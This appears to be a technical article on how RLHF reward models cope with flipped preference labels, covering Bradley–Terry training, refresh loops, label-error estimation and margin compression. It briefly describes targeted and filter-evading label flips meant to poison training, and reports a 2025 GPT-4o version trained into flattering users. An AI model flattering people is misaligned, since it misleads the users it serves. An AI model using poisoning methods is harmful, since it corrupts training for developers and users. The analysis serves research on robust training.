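# How robust continually updated reward models are to flipped preference labels

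## How a reward model is trained and kept up to date

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, towards answers that people like. The training data are mostly comparisons between answers, because people mark answers inconsistently on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that picking the best of several answers was almost as informative as marking them.

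In some comparisons, the worse answer is recorded as the preferred one. This error is called a flipped label, and the share of flipped labels in a dataset is its flip rate, written η. Many developers retrain their reward model as new comparisons arrive, and each new batch has its own flip rate, which nobody knows in advance.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking which answer the annotator preferred. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers sampled from two variants of the model, and had to pick one. They also recorded how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". Many pipelines keep only the choice. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the choice is relative. Both answers may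 be wrong, and a reward model can still learn something from which one was less wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

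Training infers the rewards from the labels by adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the loss −log σ(Δ), averaged over all pairs, where the margin Δ is the reward of the answer labelled better minus the reward of the other.

Suppose the network currently gives answer A a reward of 3.1 and answer B a reward of 1.1, and the annotator's label is A. The margin Δ is 2, the probability of that label is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator hits the wrong button and the label is B, the margin becomes −2, the probability 0.12 and the loss 2.13. The network is updated using the slope of the loss, whose size is 1 − σ(Δ), or 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one. The flipped label therefore pushes the network about seven times as hard as the correct label would have, and in the wrong direction. Correct labels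 on similar pairs push back, so the margin usually ends up smaller than it would with clean data.

A label that favours the response with the lower reward may not be a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with a margin of 2, 12 in 100 careful choices will favour B, the lower-reward response. Flips add to this ordinary disagreement, and no one can tell from a single label which of the two produced it.

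The assumption also implies that preferences are transitive, so people who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices violate this, especially when the labels pool people with different tastes. It also notes that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with held-out human labels only around 70% of the time. The remaining disagreements presumably come from flipped labels, differences in taste and reward model error.

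Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They commonly train it for only one pass through the data, because further passes lead to overfitting. This probably helps with flipped labels too, since a model trained on each wrong label only once has less opportunity to memorise it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) identifies memorised errors as the main way noisy labels damage a reward model.

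### From scores to a language model

The simplest way to use the scores is rejection sampling, which means drawing many answers to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward, and training the language model to imitate it. Meta used only this method in the early rounds of *Llama 2* and later added reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

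Left to itself, this second process runs off into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model produces ten times as often as the reference model did costs 2.3β. The penalty keeps the text coherent and varied, and it keeps the language model near the kind of answers on which the reward model learned its scores. Ye and colleagues give this last point as a primary reason for having a penalty at all, because a preference model is accurate only locally, close to its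 training data.

Under this objective, the optimal model's probability π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). In the example, A's reward is 2 higher than B's, so optimisation multiplies the odds of A against B by e², about 7, at β = 1 and by e⁴, about 55, at β = 0.5. If flipped labels had swapped the two rewards, the odds would shift towards B by the same factors. A stronger penalty (a larger β) therefore limits the damage from wrong rewards and the benefit of right ones equally.

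Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward of an answer as β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting that difference for Δ in −log σ(Δ) lets developers train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Researchers published many of the losses meant for noisy labels as versions of DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of these, robust DPO, which computes the loss for each pair in both orders and combines the two so that the expected contribution of flipped labels cancels out. The formula doesn't depend on where the margin comes from, so an engineer can apply it to a reward model by using the reward model's Δ. It is less certain that improvements measured with DPO would carry over, since the two kinds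 of training may overfit differently.

### The refresh cycle

A reward model trained once goes stale, and the usual remedy is a loop:

1. Deploy the current language model, to users or to paid annotators.
2. Sample new answers from it.
3. Collect comparisons of those answers.
4. Retrain the reward model, in most published recipes on the old comparisons together with the new.
5. Optimise the language model against the new reward model, and begin again.

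A refresh is one retraining of the reward model after a new batch of comparisons (step 4). The loop is older than today's chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model once at the start and then 19 more times during a single run, each time with a fresh final layer and one pass through all the labels collected so far. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues repeated the loop roughly weekly, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They gave annotators several versions of the language model at once to get varied data, because RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes almost the same steps for agents that interact with people. Meta has since run the cycle through 15 generations of its social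 chat models, as Nie, Guan and colleagues report in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

A reward model needs refreshing because optimisation moves the language model away from the answers that the reward model learned from. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the Anthropic work, in which the average ratio between the new and initial models' probabilities for an answer passed e²⁵, or about 70 billion, during training. Answers with such a high ratio hardly ever occur in a dataset drawn from the initial model. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on such answers, and for this reason reports gathering new comparisons with the latest model before each round of tuning.

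Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were least reliable at the highest scores, where they had the fewest examples. To test whether fresh data fixed this, they compared two training runs of about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from early models. The other used equal shares from early models, models whose answers a reward model had pre-selected, and models already updated through the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model from the mixed-data run, so the gain did not come from having more labels.

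The benefit of collecting labels continually depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for summaries from the TL;DR dataset, people preferred the results of continual collection over those of one-off collection 71% of the time. Continual collection had no clear advantage on two simpler tasks, which were continuing a text in a positive style and continuing it in a vividly descriptive style.

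Refreshing also makes the annotators' choice harder, because as the language model improves, both answers in a pair are more often good. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed with human labels on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from the pre-selected answers and 67% from the refreshed models. The *Llama 2* data show a similar pattern. Its helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of the labels where annotators had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. The flip rate may therefore rise from one batch to the next even if the pipeline works well and annotators are as careful as before.

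### Four kinds of flip

Flips differ in how they spread over the data, and the spread often matters more than the total.

Random flips affect every pair with the same probability, as when an annotator occasionally presses the wrong key. They are the easiest kind to simulate, and much of the experimental evidence concerns them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for instance, swaps the two answers in randomly chosen pairs of Anthropic's public dataset, at rates from 0% to 50%. At any rate below one half, random flips shrink the better answer's majority but don't reverse it. If 88 in 100 careful choices favour answer A and a fifth of all labels then flip at random, about 73 in 100 records still favour A. At higher flip rates, the developer needs more comparisons to see that majority clearly.

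Other flips depend on features of the pair. A tired annotator is more likely to choose the worse answer when skimming two long, similar answers about tax law than when one answer is plainly rude. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the probability of a flip as depending on the pair's content and the relation between its two answers, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes this as the typical pattern in preference data. The average flip rate can then be misleading. A rate of 10% could mean 2% on the easy four fifths of the data and 42% on the hard fifth, where only 58% of labels would favor the better answer. If the rate on the hard pairs passes 50%, the reward model learns the wrong order for them. The fraction of flipped labels therefore has to be tolerable even in the worst slice of the data, where a slice is any subset with a common feature,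 such as a topic, a language or an annotator.

A systematic inversion is a group of flips with a common cause. One could easily arise in the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers collecting that data tried to provoke harmful answers and were told to choose the *more* harmful of two, while the workers on helpfulness chose the better answer. Training on both sets therefore required reversing the harmlessness labels first. A script that skipped this step would invert every harmlessness pair and leave every helpfulness pair intact. In early versions of the experiment, workers instead had to provoke harm but pick the least harmful answer, and their confusion often led to errors in the data.

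An inversion like this makes the overall flip rate nearly meaningless. A thousand inverted pairs in a dataset of 100,000 make a flip rate of only 1%, but if they are all the pairs in one language, the flip rate in that language is 100%. Collecting more data through the same faulty script then only makes the reward model more confidently wrong. Each refresh can introduce such faults, because a new batch may come with new instructions, annotators or code. Lambert notes that buyers of preference data expect to discard a larger share of the early batches from a contract, while they and the vendor are still settling what the task is.

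Someone makes targeted flips to cause a particular change in the trained model. A contractor, for example, might reverse labels only on pairs that mention a certain company, so that responses praising it are always marked as preferred. The effect depends on how many honest comparisons bear on the same point. If there are few, a small number of flips could outweigh them, whatever their share of the whole dataset.

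Both the attacker's knowledge and the defence affect how much worse chosen flips are than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on simulated control tasks, without language models. Its adversarial version flipped labels where the reward model's prediction already leaned towards the wrong answer, so that a filter for surprising labels would miss them. In most tasks these flips did more harm than uniform random flips did under the same kind of training, but in Walker, a task with a simulated walking robot, they consistently did less.

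## Where flipped labels come from and how to estimate their share

A label can go wrong when an annotator chooses between two answers, or later in the code that turns the choice into training data. Developers usually judge label quality by how often annotators agree. That rate falls when annotators are careless, but it stays high when they all make the same mistake, and bugs in the code don't affect it.

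### Mistakes made while choosing

The most obvious cause of flipped labels is haste. In the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A summary made of copied sentences is almost always accurate, and annotators can spot copying at a glance. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the resulting shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". Annotators preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary of it 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. Fast data collection also weakened quality control. Labels typically came back within about 30 minutes, so some of a poor worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model before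 the labelling company identified that worker.

Unclear instructions can lead careful annotators to opposite choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Instructions can also change within a project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the instructions put helpfulness first for labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. If the more helpful of two answers is also the more harmful, the correct label differs between the two stages. Pooling the labels from both stages would then create flips even if no annotator made a mistake.

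Flipped labels also come from comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from the same trained model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human one.

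### Mistakes made in code

Some datasets begin as ratings, and a script then marks the higher-rated answer as preferred. If the script or the rater reads the scale backwards, the worst answer is marked as preferred. Argilla, which makes data annotation tools, found signs of this error in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Its staff sorted the preferred answers by score and noticed that some with the highest possible score had very negative written critiques. Converting ratings to preferences can also introduce errors even when the scale is read correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

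Swapped columns are an even simpler source of flipped labels. Most preference files store the chosen and rejected answers in separate columns, and a script that mixes them up flips every pair it processes. A cleaning recipe from Argilla has a judge model rate both answers again. It marks a pair as "swapped" if the higher-rated answer is in the rejected column, and as a tie if the ratings are equal or missing. The share of swapped pairs gives a rough first estimate of the flip rate, although it includes the judge's mistakes.

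### The sign error of 2019

The best-known inversion happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to continue book passages in a positive, happy style. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations people would like least.

This would normally have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole training objective, R = r − β log(π/π_ref), turns its penalty for straying from the reference model into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not set out the arithmetic, but the two reversals of the penalty presumably cancelled, leaving

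R = −r − β log(π/π_ref).

Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest-scoring text while keeping its output in natural language. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. An annotator who saw the explicit text could then have halted the run. More careful labelling would not have helped, because the labels were right and the reward was reversed. As the reward model got better at learning that people disliked explicit text, the reversed reward pushed harder towards it.

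For preference pairs, reversing the sign of the reward is equivalent to flipping every label. Suppose A is the better answer but the label says B. For a reward function r, the loss on this pair is

−log σ(r(B) − r(A)) = −log σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s = −r.

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss for s on the correctly labelled pair. So if r is the best reward function for a clean dataset, −r is the best for the same dataset with every label flipped, and it reaches exactly the same loss. An engineer watching the training curve would see nothing unusual. Accuracy on held-out labels would look normal too, if those labels had passed through the same faulty script. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the same reversal as the limiting case of a formula for noisy rewards. (The annotators in 2019 picked the best of four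 continuations. The equivalence is only approximate there, because picking the worst of four is not an exact mirror image of picking the best.)

### The noise transition matrix

A single flip rate hides whether errors run more in one direction than the other. The noise transition matrix keeps the two directions apart. For each true label, it gives the probability of each recorded label:

| | Recorded: A better | Recorded: B better |
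|---|---|---|
| True: A better | 1 − a | a |
| True: B better | b | 1 − b |

If A is truly better in a share p of the pairs, the flip rate is η = pa + (1 − p)b.

The matrix is informative only if A and B reflect a meaningful difference between the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a liking for longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data, so let A be the longer answer. Suppose annotators reject the longer answer in 5% of the pairs where it is better and prefer it in 30% of the pairs where it is worse. If it is better in half of all pairs, the flip rate is 17.5%, and the labels favour the longer answer in 62.5% of pairs. If A were instead the answer on the left, with the order random, both error rates would be 17.5% and the matrix would not show the bias towards length. Wang and colleagues assume a = b = η, a common assumption in the theory. Some training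 losses take η or the whole matrix as an input, so a poor estimate affects training directly.

Developers can estimate the matrix directly with gold items, which are comparisons whose correct label they already know. They mix these items into the annotators' ordinary work and count the wrong labels. If annotators choose B on 10 of 200 gold items where A is correct, the estimate of a is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If they choose A on 60 of 200 items where B is correct, the estimate of b is 30%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Several hundred gold items are therefore enough to estimate both rates for a whole batch, but too few to estimate them separately for every annotator, language and topic.

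Gold items tend to make the flip rate look too low. The labelling company that worked with Ziegler and colleagues built its gold set from items on which several trusted annotators agreed, which favours easy items. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, likewise took its golden set from pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Continual updating adds another problem. The company's gold items came from the original language model, so annotators could have told them apart from the real work as training changed the model's style. Both problems shrink if experts decide the correct labels for a new random sample of ordinary pairs from each batch, including hard ones. The items also have to pass through the same code as everything else, or they won't reveal a swapped column.

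### Estimating the error rate from repeated labels

Gold items are expensive, and developers often have only pairs that two or more people labelled. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five annotators each. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, and most other comparisons got a single label.

Suppose two annotators each err with probability e, independently of each other and of the pair. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

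(1 − e)² + e².

Setting this equal to an observed rate G and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2G − 1)) / 2.

For G = 73%, the square root is 0.68 and e is about 16%. An annotator who guessed on 32% of the pairs and labeled the rest correctly would have the same error rate, since half of the guesses would be wrong.

The equation has a second solution, 84%, because two annotators who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Agreement alone therefore cannot rule out that most labels are flipped, so a developer has to assume that people are mostly right.

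With three annotators, the method can estimate a separate error rate for each. Let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, minus one, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Annotator 1's error rate e₁ then satisfies (1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃, and the other two rates have matching formulas. If the three pairs agree 80%, 70% and 65% of the time, the c values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the error rates are about 5%, 16% and 28%. Three annotators are also the minimum for estimating a and b separately for each person. That model has seven unknowns (six error rates and the share p), and the eight possible patterns of three labels give seven independent frequencies. Both calculations still assume that the annotators' errors are independent.

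### What the published figures measure

Two agreement rates from OpenAI's early work recur in the literature. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes them as 76% for summarisation and 73% for general instructions. In the original summarisation work, hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, plus or minus 2 points, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the same material. The figure for general instructions comes from InstructGPT, whose training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened these annotators with a test. A second group, hired without the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so high agreement is at best a loose guide to skill.

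Later figures are similar. *RMB* reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness among student annotators. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, reports 67% when it compares each of four annotators with the others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 81% among 58 people, mostly graduate students, excluding ties. The table below applies the formula to the figures that measure, or appear to measure, agreement between pairs of annotators.

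| Source | Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries, annotator with annotator | 72% | 17% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | General instructions, screened annotators | 72.6% | 16% |
| Same | General instructions, unscreened annotators | 77.3% | 13% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Chatbot answers, no ties | 81% | 11% |
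| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 18% |
| Same | Harmlessness | 86% | 8% |

A much-repeated claim puts the share of noisy preference pairs higher, at 20% to 40%. Wang and colleagues give this as the usual range in real datasets, citing *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiles its figures from earlier work. Its only entry for human annotators is 19–37%, the rate of disagreement in the MT-Bench study, where people agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them.

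These figures are rates of disagreement between two people. Two people disagree when only one of them errs, so 19% disagreement implies an error rate of about 11%. The 37% also includes cases where only one person called a tie, which can't occur in a dataset without ties. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, but the MT-Bench study considered its annotators experts. Gao and colleagues' other entries concern AI judges and reward models. The 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench is also disagreement with human labels, so it includes human mistakes. The 20–40% range describes fairly well how often judges of preference differ, but it is a poor value to use for η.

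### Errors that annotators share

The formula for e assumes independent errors, so it underestimates the flip rate when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators have misread the same instruction, so that both choose wrongly on the same 10% of pairs, and they err independently on the rest. If their overall agreement is 73%, they must agree on 70% of the remaining pairs, which implies an independent error rate of about 18.4% there. The true flip rate is then 10% + 0.9 × 18.4%, or about 27%, while the formula still gives 16%. Hiring more annotators with the same misunderstanding would not change the estimate.

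Ziegler and colleagues have data that look like this. They asked people to pick the best of four options, so chance agreement was 25%:

| Who agreed | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and an annotator | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

On style, annotators agreed with the authors slightly more than with each other, as expected if everyone had the same aim and the authors made fewer slips. On summaries, they agreed more with each other than with the authors. (The body of the paper gives the 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and annotators, which conflicts with this table from its appendix.) With these margins of error, the 8-point gap is weak evidence of a shared bias by itself, but it fits the shortcut of choosing copied text, and the trained models did mostly copy. Users can share a bias too,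 as with the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used in training a 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered people.

Finding an error that annotators share requires comparing their labels with those of someone outside the group, such as a researcher, an expert or an annotator from another supplier. An outsider with the same misconception will miss it too.

### Weak preferences look like flips

Even with independent annotators, the 16% need not be mistakes, because careful annotators can also disagree under the Bradley–Terry model. With a reward difference of 1.66, their choices split 84 to 16, so two careful annotators would agree 73% of the time even with no labelling errors. In general, if a share P of careful choices favours A and labels flip at rate η, the recorded share favouring A is η + (1 − 2η)P. A recorded share of 82% could come from P = 82% with no flips, or from P = 90% with 10% flips.

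Pairs in which one response is clearly better help distinguish random slips from disagreement over close calls. If people press the wrong key at rate η on every pair, even the most obvious comparison will show that much disagreement. In the MT-Bench study, agreement between people and the language model GPT-4 rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Most of the disagreement therefore came from close pairs. Uniform random slips must have been rare among those annotators, though they may well be more common among hurried contractors.

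Three labels per pair, unlike two, can also show whether minority choices are spread evenly over the pairs or concentrated in some of them. The 72% agreement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* could arise if every label had a 17% chance of being the minority choice, or if annotators always agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%. In the first case, a majority vote of three would agree with a further judge 78% of the time. In the second, it would agree no more often than a single label does. The researchers found that majority votes raised agreement with their own choices from 72% to 77%, which is close to the first case. This test cannot show whether the minority choices were mistakes.

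### Disagreement or error?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each pair has a fixed probability that one answer is preferred, that disagreement is noise around it, and that enough labels will average the noise away. Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since one user wants a detailed answer that another finds too long. *Helpful or Safe?* raises the same issue with UltraFeedback, where a common version of the data reduces scores for four qualities to one winner. On this view, "correcting" a minority's labels removes a real group's preferences from the data.

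*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides some practical support for keeping such labels. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that both views assume a label expresses a preference. They looked at 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

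Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the annotators who were least consistent across similar prompts changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure isn't a flip rate, because people rated single prompts rather than choosing between answers, and a changed majority does not show which majority was right. Consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter removed mostly lenient people. Part of this link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They take the link as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also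 consider the objection that noise models with separate parameters for each annotator and item could account for these patterns. They reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording.

A workable rule for someone running a pipeline is to count a label as flipped if the annotator would withdraw it after rereading the pair and the instructions. Two results suggest that people would withdraw a fair number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. When the MT-Bench team showed people a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, those people called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of this agreement is surely deference to colleagues or to GPT-4.

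A cheaper check is to give annotators some of their old pairs again without showing them their first choice. If a person has a stable preference and slips at rate e each time, the same formula applies to how often they agree with themselves. Suppose annotators match their own earlier choices 90% of the time and each other's 73% of the time. The 90% implies a slip rate of about 5%. Stable differences between people could explain the remaining disagreement if any two annotators held opposite preferences on about 21% of pairs. The 5% also includes indifference, because someone with no firm view may answer differently the second time. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same wrong choice, so detecting that error requires comparing their choices with an outsider's.

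## How many flipped labels the theory allows

When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, a reward model usually still learns the correct ranking, but it needs more data and its margins are smaller. Much smaller shares of flipped labels can do lasting damage when the flips are concentrated in one part of the data or when someone chooses which labels to flip.

### Random flips shrink the margins

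The formula given earlier for the recorded share adds the surviving labels for A to the flipped labels for B. If careful annotators prefer A to B with probability p and labels flip at rate η, it is

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

When η is below ½, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so the better answer keeps its majority. At ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the worse answer gets the majority. *ROPO* (2024) expresses the same result as the distance that flips move the best-fitting model's preference probability, which is 2η|p − ½|. This distance is largest for clear preferences and zero for an evenly split pair.

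With enough labels, ordinary Bradley–Terry training finds the margin whose sigmoid is q. A true margin of 2 means p = 0.881. At η = 0.3, q is 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.3 = 0.652, and the learned margin is ln(0.652/0.348), or about 0.63. If careful annotators chose A every time, q would be 0.7 and the learned margin would be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In general, the learned margin cannot exceed ln((1 − η)/η).

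| True margin | Learned at 10% flips | At 20% | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Cap | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Small margins are multiplied by roughly 1 − 2η, and large ones shrink more because the cap limits them. When 30% of labels are flipped, a reward model can still score the better answer higher, but it loses most of the difference in margin between "better" and "much better".

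Wang and colleagues give the formula for undoing the compression. If m is the learned margin and a = η/(1 − η), the true margin is ln[(e^m − a)/(1 − a·e^m)]. This turns 0.63 back into 2, but near the cap, a tiny training error causes a large error in the corrected value. At η = 0.3, a learned margin of 0.80 corresponds to a true margin of 3.7, and 0.84 to 5.6.

All these figures treat each pair separately. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its margins have to add up, but the margins compressed by flipped labels don't. Suppose A is truly 4 above C, and B is 3.9 above C. Annotators compared A with C directly, but they compared B only with a fourth answer, D, and then D with C. Each of these two steps has a true margin of 1.95. At 30% flips, the model learns to put A 0.81 above C, while the two smaller steps put B 1.24 above C. It therefore wrongly ranks B above A, even though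 every pair that annotators compared is in the right order. The learned margin between B and C also exceeds the cap, which applies only to directly compared pairs. Direct comparisons of A and B would reduce this error, so it matters most for answers that the data connect only indirectly.

Measurements broadly agree with the formula. When *Aligning to Illusions* flipped labels at random, the reward margin fell steadily, while the smaller of its two reward models stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels flipped. In theory, margins should halve when 25% of labels are flipped if the margins are small, and at about 20% if the true margin is 2. The smaller model's margin halved at 16%, which fits a model with fairly large margins. The larger model's margin halved at 33%, which is higher than the formula allows, perhaps because that model had not fully fitted its labels.

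### What compressed margins do to the language model

Compression alone does not affect rejection sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does affect reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In the earlier example, a margin of 2 at β = 0.5 multiplied the odds of A against B by about 55. With 30% of the labels flipped, the learned margin shrinks to 0.63, which multiplies the odds by only 3.5. Suppose the reference model produces B, a fluent but wrong answer, 20 times as often as A. Training on the clean rewards would make A more likely than B by 2.7 to 1. Training on the compressed rewards would leave B ahead by 5.7 to 1, even though the reward model ranks the two answers correctly.

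Compression therefore acts much like a stronger penalty. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes how the language model stays where it started as β grows without limit, and puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward as β approaches zero.

Lowering β can restore the original odds multiplier for one true margin, but not for all of them. Setting β to 0.157 brings the multiplier for a true margin of 2 back to 55, but the multiplier for a margin of 0.5 becomes 3.5 instead of the original 2.7, and for a margin of 4 it becomes about 176 instead of 2,981. Training then favors slight advantages too strongly and penalizes serious faults too weakly. A developer who rescales rewards to a fixed spread after every refresh makes much the same adjustment, possibly without noticing that the flip rate has changed.

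### The price in data

Flips also make a majority harder to detect. Suppose careful annotators prefer response A 55% of the time. With n labels, the standard error of the recorded share is about 0.5/√n. A developer needs 400 labels for the 5-point lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. If 30% of labels are flipped, the lead shrinks to 2 points, and the developer needs 2,500 labels to meet the same threshold.

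For small margins like this one, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, it takes 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A set of 100,000 comparisons is therefore as informative as 36,000 clean ones if 20% are flipped, and as 64,000 if 10% are. Halving the flip rate from 20% to 10% helps as much as collecting 78% more labels.

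Flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the margin is large, because clean labels on a clear pair nearly all agree and even a few flips add a lot of noise. Even if the developer knows the flip rate η exactly, measuring a margin of 2 takes about 2.3 times as many labels at 10% flips, and 13.5 times as many at 30%, as it would take with clean labels to reach the same precision.

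Theorems give the same square law for whole models, as long as the model is linear. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the prompt and answer. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. For DPO with d such weights and n labels, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error by a constant times

(1/(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n).

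For a fixed error, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. This result assumes random flips at a known rate, a starting model whose answers vary enough to cover the features, and a training loss that corrects for the flips. With the ordinary loss, more labels make the estimate of the compressed margin more precise but don't correct the compression.

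A better algorithm probably cannot avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, arrive at it from research on privacy, where a system deliberately flips some labels so that nobody can be sure what an annotator chose. They cite an existing lower bound that matches this factor.

### The limit of one half applies within each slice

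The derivation above assumed one flip rate for every pair. If rates differ, the derivation holds separately for each group of pairs that the model can tell apart. Suppose 4% of all labels are flipped, and all of them are in a slice that makes up 5% of the data. The flip rate in that slice is then 80%, and a model that fits the slice separately learns a true margin of 2 as −0.99, so it scores the worse answers higher there.

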